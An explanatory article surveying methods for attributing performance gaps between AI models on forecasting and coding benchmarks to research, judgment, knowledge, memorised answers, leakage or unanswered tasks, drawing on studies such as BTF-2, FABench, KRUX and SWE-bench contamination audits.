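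Searching well also takes judgment. On the question about the Brazilian bill, Opus gave a 30% chance of approval. It made 17 searches about bill numbers and procedure, and none about COP30, the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host. The government wanted to show the law at the summit, and the chamber passed it 12 days before the opening. Opus didn't search for the summit because it hadn't asked why the government might want the bill passed now. In a second run, Opus found the summit and still gave only 35%, so supplying the missing fact would probably not have fixed this forecast.

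### Swapping the research between models

A more direct test would have each model judge the other's research. With two models this gives four combinations, and BTF-2 has measured only the two in which each model judges its own. If Gemini's advantage in judgment is 0.012 whatever the evidence, the other two scores follow:

| | Opus judges | Gemini judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus's research | 0.131 (measured) | 0.119 (predicted) |
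| Gemini's research | 0.155 (predicted) | 0.143 (measured) |

The predicted score of 0.119 would match that of the much more elaborate agent that Liptay and colleagues built from several runs and corrections. If Gemini scored no better than 0.131 with Opus's research, its advantage in judgment would be limited to summaries like GPT-5's. If Opus scored much better than 0.155 with Gemini's research, Opus's loss on the summaries would be due more to the summaries or the prompt than to the quality of its own research.

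When testers swap research between models, they should present all of it in the same format, including the research a model did itself, because framing can affect whether a model searches again. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) gave models identical search results, framed either as the outcome of the model's own search or as something it was observing. In 91.9% of the cases where searching again was correct and a model did so under only one framing, it did so as an observer.

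FutureSearch believes its comparison is the first to separate research from judgment in frontier models, but it doesn't swap research between models. The closest published results each supply part of that test. Bosse and colleagues had three models forecast from GPT-5's research and two from Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but no model forecast from both, so their data can't show whether a model forecasts better from one than from the other. *RAP* (2026) takes four models' complete research histories, exchanges them between a task about the present state of a research field and one about its future, and regenerates only the final judgment. Each model receives only its own histories, but the same procedure would work between models.

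Other researchers can at least repeat the shared-evidence test with different evidence. FutureSearch has published the BTF-2 questions, nearly all with a research dossier of about 12,000 characters. Its best agent compiled the dossiers, so they are another third-party source. If Opus also trailed Gemini when given these dossiers, the result would depend less on GPT-5's summaries.

### Bench to the Future 3

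The third edition has 2,386 questions, of which 371 ask for a number. FutureSearch scores the numeric answers with a measure similar to the Brier score and counts each one three times. Claude Opus 5 leads the single models at 0.120, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 0.132, GPT-6 Astra at 0.135 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.137. GLM-5.3 scores 0.149.

All of these agents did their own research, and the leaderboard has no condition in which they all work from the same evidence, so it can't show whether the newer Claude models still owe their lead to research. The Claude models also ran at very high reasoning effort, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium and GPT-6 Astra at low. Some of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra may come from this difference in effort.

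The scaffold can also affect how much research a model does. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, lists the same model separately for each scaffold. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) compared the company's own scaffold with those supplied by the models' developers, using an earlier version of the benchmark with 1,907 questions. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 in its developer's scaffold, at about four times the cost. Opus 4.8 showed no significant change at high effort. FutureSearch attributes the difference to factors such as the number of rounds allowed and whether searches run one at a time or together. These settings affect the score partly by determining what evidence a model has time to find.

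### Eight models in four information settings

Testers can also vary how much each model is able to look up. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) did this in October with the FABench benchmark, in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. Its 287 questions are all posed as of 1 July 2026. Eight models answered them with no tools, with a saved archive of news and Wikipedia pages, with a filtered web search, and with both the archive and the search.

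FABench converts the Brier score into the Brier Index,

BI = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one that always predicts 50% scores 50. The last column of the table gives the average number of pages a model read per question when it had both sources.

| Model | No tools | Archive | Filtered web | Both | Pages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
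| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by 3.6 points without tools but by only 0.3 with both sources, so research removes nearly all of the gap. Opus ranks first without tools, but GPT-6 Astra ranks first with both sources. Each model answered each question only once per setting, so leads of about a point are unreliable.

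Wang and colleagues found that a model's gain from research correlates weakly with its score without tools (a rank correlation of 0.24) and strongly with the number of pages it reads (0.83). This doesn't establish that reading more pages would help Opus, because the models chose how much to read and ran in different scaffolds. Claude ran in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex CLI, and the rest in the researchers' own software. Qwen3.8-27B read five times as many pages as Opus but gained slightly less.

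Two other studies suggest that the quality of research matters more than the amount. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast the same events repeatedly as new articles appeared, and measured how much new evidence each model recorded in its notes. The amount of new evidence correlated at 0.74 with how much a model's forecasts improved, compared with 0.49 for the number of articles it opened and 0.31 for the number of searches. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to do its own research. With training, the model's searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, while its accuracy rose and its calibration error fell by 31%.

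*Forecast-Dojo* didn't test Gemini, but it offers indirect support for the view that Opus 4.6 is good at research. Its Brier scores add up the errors over every possible outcome, so they are higher than those in BTF-2. Without tools, Opus 4.6 scored 0.762, worse than GLM-5's 0.731. With tools, it scored 0.603, better than GLM-5's 0.625. Research improved Opus's score by 0.159, the most of the five proprietary models, perhaps partly because it started from the worst score of the five.

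Models with the same access to information can still end up with different evidence. In FABench, all the models could search the same sources, but each read different pages, so the benchmark measures how much research helps each model but not how well the models judge the same pages. One question asked whether India would launch an uncrewed test flight by mid-September. With only the archive, every model put the chance at 40% or less. With the filtered web search, four of them raised their estimates to between 50% and 75%. Two of these cited a possible launch window from social media and gave it more weight than the program head's newer statement that the launch would come at the end of the year or later. The launch did not happen in time, so better access made these forecasts worse, because the models misjudged what they found.

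For some questions, research adds little useful information. In *rTaste* (2026), six frontier models proposed small experiments and forecast the results. With their own reading and searching, they did not do measurably better than a model that saw only the original paper and the experimental plans. Each condition ran once, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

### Leakage of later events

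A pastcasting test goes wrong if a model learns about events that occurred after the forecast date. This can happen in training, if the training data include later information, or during the test, if a search returns it. Researchers call both leakage.

A small amount of leakage can create a large gap. Suppose two models would both have a Brier score of 0.143, but one learned the outcomes of 8% of the questions in training. Its error on those questions is close to zero, so its score falls to 0.92 × 0.143 = 0.132, a lead about as large as Opus's over Gemini. Giving both models the same evidence wouldn't remove this lead, because one would still have the outcomes from training, and the lead would look like better judgment.

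For this reason, Liptay and colleagues limited their comparison to models whose training data ended before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after that date when it answered the same forecasting questions.

Claude Opus 5's training data run to May 2026, the month in which some of the questions in BTF-3 begin, so FutureSearch checked whether the model was recalling outcomes. Opus 5 got none of five questions right about hard-to-guess events in May, such as the winner of the Eurovision Song Contest. Its lead was no larger on questions closer to its training period, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of the other models. In its largest wins, it relied on sources that dated from before the questions and were available to every model. Five questions are too few to rule out occasional recall, but all the checks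 suggest that recall doesn't explain the model's lead.

They don't remove a milder advantage, which is that a model with newer training data knows the recent news better. This can help it search even if it knows no outcomes. On BTF-3, the training data of the two GLM models probably end in mid-2025 and those of the leading Claude model in May 2026, so recency is confounded with the models' other differences. On FABench, Claude Opus 5.5 has both the latest training data, to June 2026, and the best score without tools. That score, 55.0, is too low to suggest that it knows the outcomes, since always answering 62%, the share of questions that resolved "yes", would score about 51.5.

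Leakage through search is harder to exclude. Old web pages acquire new text, so Wang and colleagues had a language model that couldn't see the question check every page from the live web for later information. It withheld 16.0% of the pages. A more thorough second check of 3,087 pages found only 14 that the first had wrongly let through. The saved archive can't leak this way, and no model scored more than 1.5 points higher with the web search than with the archive, which limits how much leaked pages could have helped.

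The search tool in BTF-2 can leak hindsight in a subtler way. It runs each query through a current search engine and then drops any page that isn't in the saved collection. As Wang and colleagues point out, pages can still rank highly because later events made them prominent. Only the agents doing their own research used this tool, since GPT-5 had gathered the shared summaries in October 2025. Any hindsight in the ranking would therefore have helped only those agents, and its effect would be included in the 0.024 attributed to research skill.

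### Bias, information and noise

Two forecasters can differ for several reasons, even with identical evidence. In 2021, Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers proposed a model that divides these reasons into bias, information and noise. This division is finer than the split into calibration and refinement, because refinement falls both when a forecaster lacks information and when its forecasts vary at random.

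The model imagines a hidden quantity Z, which follows a bell curve with mean m and variance 1. The event happens if Z is above 0. The forecaster sees only an imperfect reading of it, X, and states the probability

p = Φ(X / √(1 − γ)),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Three numbers describe the reading:

- Bias, μ, is the amount by which X is too high or too low on average.
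- Information, γ, is the covariance between X and Z. It runs from 0, when the reading has no connection to the outcome, to 1, when it determines the outcome.
- Noise, δ, is variation in X that has nothing to do with the outcome. The total variance of X is γ + δ.

For example, a forecaster with γ = 0.5 and a reading of 0.5 states a probability of Φ(0.71), or 76%. If noise raises the reading to 0.9, the forecast rises to 90%, although the forecaster has no new information.

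Averaging several forecasts from the same model cancels much of the noise but adds no information. If the gap between two models shrinks when researchers average several runs of each, noise probably accounted for part of the gap.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 forecasting questions, rewarding each version with a different scoring formula, and tested them on 965 new questions. Every version received the same news summaries. The table compares the version trained on the Brier score with one trained on the log score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The last three columns give each component's estimated contribution to the improvement over the untrained model, as a percentage of that model's Brier score.

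| Training reward | Brier score | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.1653 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

The two versions are almost equally accurate, but the first is less noisy and the second uses more information. This difference persisted when Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for each reward.

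Their results also allow a rough check of the noise estimates. Taking the median of five forecasts should remove most of the lead that comes from a model being less noisy. For the version trained on the log score, the lead over the untrained model shrank by 23%, close to the 26% of its improvement that the method attributes to noise. For the version trained on the Brier score, the lead shrank by 16%, although the method attributes only 4% to noise. The estimates are useful but not exact.

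"Information" in this model means how much of the available evidence ends up in the forecast, not access to information. All the versions read the same summaries, so none could have gained information by searching better. The study also compared versions of one model instead of rival models. Applying the method to both tests in BTF-2 could show whether Opus mainly lost information when it switched to the summaries, as the research explanation predicts, or became noisier or more biased.

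Rival models differ in bias. *OptimismBench* (2026) gave 16 models the same scenarios, and 14 leaned towards optimistic forecasts while two Claude models leaned towards pessimistic ones. The bias disappeared when the scenario stated the probability.

All the models tested by Bosse and colleagues leaned towards "yes". Their average forecasts ranged from 37% to 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. This bias adds at least 0.08² = 0.006 to the Brier score at the lower end of the range and 0.13² = 0.017 at the upper end. Two models at opposite ends could therefore have Brier scores about 0.01 apart even if they had read the same evidence and understood it equally well.

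## Knowledge held by the model

Two forecasting models given the same research during a test can still differ in what they learned in training. The one that knows more may do better because it can fill in what the documents leave out. To measure this effect, most experiments supply facts that the models may lack.

### The supplied-knowledge experiment

The basic experiment has two rounds. In the first, each model answers the questions unaided. In the second, the testers add the facts that each question requires to the prompt, using the same facts for every model and leaving out the answer. If one model leads because it knows more, its lead should shrink in the second round. An invented example:

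| | Unaided | With the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 78% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% |
| Gap in percentage points | 20 | 8 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.85 | 0.42 |

The gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, which attributes 60% of it to knowledge. In log-odds, model A rises from 0.85 to 1.27 and model B from 0 to 0.85, so the gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.42, or by about half. The shares differ because the 8 points between 70% and 78% are a larger difference in log-odds than the 8 points between 50% and 58%. Both shares are correct, so a claim about how much of a gap knowledge explains needs to include the scale.

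If the testers gave the facts only to model B, they would overestimate how much of the gap comes from knowledge. B would score 70%, the same as model A unaided, but A also gained 8 points from the facts, so it lacked some of them too. The one-sided test would show that B with the facts matches A without them, but it wouldn't show that the two models would score the same if they knew the same things.

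The supplied text can also improve the model's results without filling a gap in its knowledge. A list of exactly the right facts hints at how to solve the problem, and a careless list may contain the answer. A useful control is a list containing only facts the model has already thought of.

### KRUX

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, ran this experiment on science questions. The paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Their method, called KRUX, takes the facts from a model's written reasoning:

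1. A source model answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, lists the facts in that reasoning as general sentences that don't refer to the question.
3. The tested model receives the list together with the question. The researchers repeat this five times with the facts in a different order.

Researchers tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and three retrained versions of each. These versions were retrained on reasoning that R1 had written for math problems, science questions, or both.

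On GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark, the original Qwen scored 35.3% unaided, 34.2% with facts from its own reasoning (the control), and 47.2% with facts from R1's reasoning. Llama scored 28.1%, 29.1% and 43.6% in the same three conditions. The six retrained versions also gained 11 to 18 points when the facts came from R1's reasoning instead of their own. Li and colleagues conclude that recalling relevant knowledge is a bottleneck, even for models that have learned to reason at length.

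They also report a one-sided comparison, in which the original models with R1's facts outperform the retrained models without them. On GPQA, the original Qwen scores 47.2% with R1's facts, while the version trained on both kinds of reasoning scores 40.8% without them. When both receive the facts, the retrained version leads by 54.5% to 47.2%.

Each cell in the table shows the lead in percentage points, calculated from the models' scores, first when the models have facts from their own reasoning and then when they have facts from R1's. LabBench consists of questions about laboratory biology.

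| Lead | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | LabBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained Qwen over original Qwen | 6.6 → 7.3 | 6.7 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 2.5 |
| Retrained Llama over original Llama | 10.4 → 11.2 | 16.1 → 12.2 | 2.2 → 6.4 |
| Original Qwen over original Llama | 5.2 → 3.6 | 11.3 → 8.3 | −3.5 → −0.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, giving both models the same facts removes 58% of the retrained Qwen's lead over the original Qwen and 24% of the retrained Llama's lead over the original Llama. It also shrinks Qwen's lead over Llama by about a quarter. On GPQA it reduces neither retrained model's lead, because the original and retrained models gain about equally. A lack of knowledge can therefore lower both models' scores substantially without explaining the gap between them. Many of the other changes are too small to interpret, since reordering the facts alone moved scores by 1 to 3 points on GPQA and LabBench.

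Li and colleagues manually reviewed the lists from 300 pieces of reasoning and found none that gave away the answer. They also point out that a model's score barely changes when it receives facts from its own reasoning. But that check can't detect leaks, because a leaked answer would only lead the model to the answer it had already given. One published example comes close to a leak. The question asks which of four structures a gene therapy does not involve, and the last "fact" from Qwen's reasoning is that the process does not involve R-loops, one of the four options.

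A further test mixed each question's facts with facts from five other questions on the same subject. The original Qwen's gain on MMLU-Pro fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4, so both models could still use the facts in a longer, less focused list. The question's own facts were still in the list, however, and could still have hinted at the answer. The gain also depended on which model wrote the list. When the facts came from R1's reasoning, the original Qwen gained 13.0 points on GPQA with a list written by R1 and 8.5 with one written by a Qwen3 model.

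### Knowing a fact and recalling it

Supplying a fact helps both a model that never learned it and one that learned it but didn't recall it. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues used the versions trained only on math reasoning. These did better than the original models on science questions, although their extra training contained no science.

The researchers turned the facts in these models' reasoning into multiple-choice questions. On the facts from GPQA, the original Qwen got 72.3% right and the math-trained version 73.0%. The original Llama got 70.9% and its math-trained version 68.9%. The math training had therefore added little knowledge of these facts. Yet when the original Qwen was given the facts from the math-trained version's reasoning, its score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.0% to 63.7%. Since the original Qwen could already recognise most of these facts, the most likely explanation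 is that reasoning at length had brought up relevant facts that the original model had not used on its own.

One weakness of this explanation is that the original model may recall these facts less reliably than the quiz suggests, because picking a fact from a list is easier than recalling it unaided. The tests also cover only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which hold much less knowledge than the leading models. Supplied facts might help a leading model less, or help it only on more obscure subjects.

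### Fast and slow answers

*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, Gao and Wu, AAAI 2026) separates a model's knowledge from its reasoning without giving it extra information. The model gets each question twice, once with a prompt to answer immediately and once with a prompt that lets it reason first. The paper counts accuracy on the immediate answers as knowledge and the change in accuracy with reasoning as the contribution of reasoning.

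The change has two parts, because reasoning corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If F is the accuracy of fast answers, c is the share of wrong fast answers that reasoning corrects, and o is the share of right ones that it spoils, then

slow accuracy = F + c × (1 − F) − o × F.

On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen 7B has a fast accuracy of 67.8%. Reasoning corrects 36.5% of its wrong answers and makes 11.4% of its right answers wrong. This adds 11.8 points and subtracts 7.7, for a slow accuracy of about 71.8%.

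Yang, Gao and Wu tested 15 open models this way. On average, reasoning raised accuracy by 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered it by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science. The accuracy of Qwen's slow answers rose by 31.1 points between the 1.5-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions, and 25.6 of those points came from better fast answers.

The method also divides the gap between two models. These three divisions follow from the MMLU scores:

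| Lead in slow accuracy | Total | From knowledge | From reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B over Qwen 32B | 4.5 | −1.8 | 6.3 |
| Phi 14B over LLaMA 70B | 1.7 | −3.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 32B over Qwen 7B | 9.3 | 11.7 | −2.4 |

The first two rows are plausible. QwQ is a reasoning model, and Phi is much smaller than LLaMA 70B, so we would expect both to have an advantage in reasoning rather than knowledge. In the last row, the larger Qwen gains less from reasoning than the smaller one because it has fewer wrong answers to correct, not because it reasons worse. If it had started from the smaller model's 67.8% and still corrected 33.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.8% of right ones, reasoning would have added about 6.3 points, compared with the smaller model's 4.0.

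Fast accuracy also includes correct answers that come from sources other than knowledge, such as lucky guesses and easy arithmetic that a model can do without writing out steps. Yang, Gao and Wu tested only multiple-choice questions and no model above 100 billion parameters.

### Supplying solved steps

Testers can also supply parts of the solution. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) calls its method Scaffolded Task Design. "Scaffolding" here means temporary help for a learner, as in education, not the software around a model.

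A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, breaks each problem into steps and solves them. The researchers keep a problem only if that model reaches the right answer no matter how many of the solved steps it is given. They then take the problems a smaller model failed and give it the first solved step, then the first two, and so on, always leaving it the last step. One problem asks how much Janet earns each day by selling eggs. The solver has to add up the eggs she uses, subtract them from the total and multiply the rest by the price. In the paper, a model given only the sum still fails, but it succeeds when it is also given the subtraction. It can do the multiplication alone but not both remaining steps together.

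An and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on school math, harder math, and arithmetic with dates and times. Giving the models help raised scores on all three, but least on school math, where they already solved 78% to 94% of the problems. The researchers also tested single steps separately and found that the models had different weaknesses. In the harder math problems, the two Qwen models solved 20% of the steps about the domain and range of functions, while the other four models solved 43% to 55%.

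To check for leaked answers, An and colleagues replaced the solved values with uninformative text, and accuracy fell from 100% to about 12% in three models. This rules out the longer prompt as the main cause of the gains, but it doesn't rule out leaked answers, because removing them would produce the same fall. The remaining 12% may partly come from extra attempts, since a problem counts as solved if the model succeeds with any amount of help.

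A solved step contains facts, calculations and a decision about what to calculate next. If providing solved steps closes the gap between two models, the trailing model may have lacked any of these. The method can therefore locate a weakness but can't show that the weakness is a lack of knowledge.

### What each method counts as knowledge

The methods disagree most about facts that a model has learned but recalls only when it reasons at length:

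| Method | What it counts as knowledge | How it treats a fact the model recalls only by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| KRUX | Facts that raise the score when supplied | As missing knowledge, if the model didn't recall it |
| Fast and slow answers | Whatever the model gets right without reasoning | As reasoning |
| Scaffolded Task Design | Doesn't separate knowledge from reasoning | As part of a step |

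Suppose a chemistry question depends on the boiling point of ethanol. Model A recalls it only after writing a few lines about alcohols, while model B has learned it equally well but answers before recalling it. If KRUX supplied the boiling point, B would catch up, and A's lead would look like a difference in knowledge. In a comparison of fast and slow answers, both models would fail when answering fast and only A would improve when answering slowly, so the same lead would look like a difference in reasoning. Both results would be correct, because A's reasoning helps it recall what it has learned. KRUX found this kind of advantage in the math-trained models, so it is probably common.

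*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) avoids the problem by grading the written reasoning itself, with one score for factual correctness and another for how much the steps contribute. But a model can state correct facts that don't help, or leave out facts it knows, so this method doesn't measure everything a model knows either.

### Separate abilities for AI scientists

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) takes a statistical approach. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs on scientific tasks in eight areas, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds.

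For each area, experts wrote two sets of quiz questions, one on the facts the tasks require and one on the reasoning. The researchers fitted the two-parameter formula from item response theory to each set to estimate every model's knowledge and reasoning abilities in each area. They then predicted which runs would succeed from these abilities, the task's area and breadth, the scaffold, and the length of the tool descriptions.

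Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation the formula explained, and the breadth of the task for 30.1%. The scaffold accounted for 1.5% and the length of the tool descriptions for 0.1%. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model matters far more than the scaffold.

As with the leaderboards, the scaffold's small share depends partly on the choice of scaffolds and models. The two scaffolds differ mainly in how the model writes its requests for tools, and neither adds planning, memory or checking. The models, however, range from a 2024 chat model to a much stronger one from late 2025.

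The division between knowledge and reasoning is less certain than the one between model and scaffold. Only three models took each quiz, which is too few to estimate question difficulty well. The models also differ in many other ways, and the formula may count some of those differences as reasoning ability. Still, the quiz questions come from outside the benchmark, so the ability estimates are not just the benchmark score in another form.

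The study also gave the models steps from earlier runs. In areas with a fixed procedure, such as building a machine learning pipeline, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. For identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning chemical syntheses, early steps didn't help, and the models improved only when given nearly complete solutions. This suggests that they lacked more than a few starting facts in those areas.

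### Memorised answers

A model may also have seen a benchmark's questions and answers in training. Remembering an answer is a kind of knowledge, but it doesn't help with any other task. The supplied-knowledge experiment can't distinguish it from ordinary knowledge. If A remembers the answers and B doesn't, supplying the necessary facts will help B more, just as it would if A knew the facts and B didn't.

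Researchers look for memorised answers in several ways:

- **Withholding information.** Testers remove something that the task requires and see whether the model succeeds anyway. *ReplicationBench* (2025) asks agents to reproduce results from astrophysics papers. Without the tools to run any code, the agents still gave the right answer in fewer than 9% of cases.
- **Changing the surface.** Testers rename or rewrite the material without changing the task. A model that relies on memory should do worse.
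- **Comparing text.** Testers measure how much of a model's answer matches the published one. *PatchBench* (2026) warns that simple measures can miss a memorised repair that differs only in an error message or a comment.
- **Repeating the task in separate sessions.** *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) assumes that a model with a memorised solution will produce it every time. But so will a model that finds the only sensible one-line repair.
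- **Comparing old and new tasks.** A model can't have memorised a task that didn't exist when its training ended.

### Evidence from SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified tasks are at high risk of appearing in models' training data because they come from 12 popular public projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so after receiving only a task's ID. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not that having seen them raised their scores.

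Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models a bug report and the project's name, but not the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best model, o3, named the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but no model exceeded 53% on tasks from seven other popular projects. Some bug reports mention the file, but o3 still got 70% right on Verified when the researchers left those reports out.

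Part of the difference may come from the projects. The seven others include PyTorch and pandas, which are large, and Liang and colleagues didn't report the sizes of the seven. The comparison within the original 12 projects is better evidence. Accuracy there was lower on recent bugs, most of which date from after the benchmark was created.

In another test, eight models received the lines just before a repair and were asked to continue. The share of tasks in which a model reproduced at least one part of the repair exactly ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Some repairs are short enough to guess, but guessing is unlikely to explain why Claude 4 Opus did this far more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (12.3%).

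Other audits have found little or no effect. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites the original SWE-bench paper, which found no link between a task's difficulty and its date. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired compiler bugs at least as often when the official repair came after the model's release as when it came before. *DDBench* (2026) examined 204 successful repairs of distributed-systems bugs, along with the bugs' dates, and found no strong evidence of memorisation. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), successful solutions to code restructuring and test-writing tasks looked little like the published ones.

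These results don't contradict the evidence from SWE-bench Verified, because three of the four concern less famous benchmarks. The fourth dates from SWE-bench's release in 2023, before any of the models in the tests above. Comparing tasks by date also works only if some of them are newer than the model's training data. If the training data includes all the tasks, the comparison will show no effect of date, however much the model has memorised.

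### Whether memorisation explains a gap

Memorised answers explain a gap only if one model benefits from them more than the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, provide the most direct test. They reworded the bug reports, changed the names in each project (`QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code and rewrote the parts near the bug. The programs still behaved the same way and still contained the bug. Three models attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in both forms, in the same scaffold:

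| Model | Original | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |

DeepSeek leads GPT-5.4-mini by 26.0 points on the original tasks and by 31.2 on the disguised ones. Familiarity with the projects therefore doesn't explain DeepSeek's lead and may have hidden part of it. DeepSeek seems to have made up for the lost familiarity by exploring more, taking about 100 steps per task instead of 46. GPT-5.4-mini leads GPT 5.1 by 2.2 points on the original tasks but trails it by 0.6 on the disguised ones. Its lead may have come from familiarity, though a gap that small could also be due to chance.

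The disguise may also make the tasks harder for reasons unrelated to memory, since odd names are harder to follow. Chen and colleagues tested this on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 19 of them (17.3%) in each form. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance variation could hide a drop that small. Knowing how Django organises its code is also useful to a programmer, so not all of the loss reflects memorised answers.

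When *BenchChecker* (2026) removes the tasks it identifies as contaminated, the scores of the ten leading systems on SWE-bench Verified fall by up to 11.8% of their original value. The loss is below 10% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour and above 20% on those that would take one to four hours. Memorisation could therefore matter most on the hard tasks that separate the leading systems.

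Newer models differ widely in how much they copy. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents build whole programs from a specification and measures how much of their code matches the public original in identical runs of 12 tokens. The highest share in any one case was 98.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 14.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 copied more than half of its code in 30 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. If Fable 5 led on this benchmark, memorized code could well explain its lead. Comparing the two models on programs that became public only after both had finished training would test this.

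## Which tasks each model attempts

To attribute a gap to knowledge, evidence or prompts, researchers need both models' results on the same tasks. But two models' scores on the same benchmark can cover different tasks. A model may refuse a task, crash, or decline to answer when its confidence is low. Some benchmarks let models choose their own tasks, and evaluators sometimes run a model on only part of a benchmark. If one model's tasks were easier than the other's, equally good models can get different scores.

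### How answers go missing

Missing answers often account for only a small share of failures. When Kelly and colleagues put simple questions to 18 models, 95% of the 5,823 failed attempts were wrong answers. Providers blocked the response in 3% of the failures, the response hit the length limit in 2%, and software errors caused 0.1%.

Averages like these can hide one model that leaves many questions unanswered. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, ran 17 models on 2,131 question variants each. A reasoning version of Mistral's Ministral gave no usable answer to 757 of them (36%), compared with 47 (2%) for Claude Fable 5. Each of these failures scored zero, so the Ministral model could not have scored above 64%. In *ManagerBench* (2025), where models choose between two courses of action, Gemini gave no valid answer 44.5% of the time with a limit on its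 reasoning and 0.2% without one.

*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models that judge texts, found that rewording a prompt could change whether a judge answered. Given identical prompts, one judge declined to rate a quarter of the texts for relevance, and another declined none.

### Counting a missing answer as a failure or dropping it

If a model attempts a share r of the tasks and solves a share s of those, its score is r × s when the evaluator counts missing answers as failures and s when the evaluator excludes those tasks. If the model had attempted every task, its score would have been between r × s, if it failed all the missing tasks, and r × s + (1 − r), if it solved them all.

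Suppose model A attempts every task and solves 70%, while model B attempts 80% of the tasks and solves 80% of those. B leads by 10 points if the evaluator leaves the unattempted tasks out of B's score, and trails by 6 if they count as failures. If B had attempted every task, it would have scored between 64% and 84%, so the data don't show which model is better. *JudgeSense* reports worst-case bounds of this kind, which are wide where refusals are common.

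Benchmarks differ in how they treat missing or unusable answers. *JMed48k* (2026), which uses Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and lost results as wrong, so that every model's score covers the same questions. FABench averages only the questions with a valid forecast, according to Wang and colleagues. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, drops refusals, then checks whether replacing each one with the most common answer to that question changes its results.

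Counting every missing answer as wrong can penalise sensible behaviour. When *JMed48k* removed the images from exam questions, the GPT-5 models sometimes replied that the figure was missing. A doctor would want that reply, but it scored zero, while a lucky guess would have earned a point.

Forecasting benchmarks can enter a neutral forecast for each question a model leaves unanswered. ForecastBench, a public benchmark that adds new questions every two weeks, requires a model to answer 95% of its questions and enters 50% for the rest (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). Each 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that averages 0.10 on the questions it answers would score 0.1075 overall if it left 5% unanswered. A model that averages worse than 0.25 would improve its score by leaving some unanswered.

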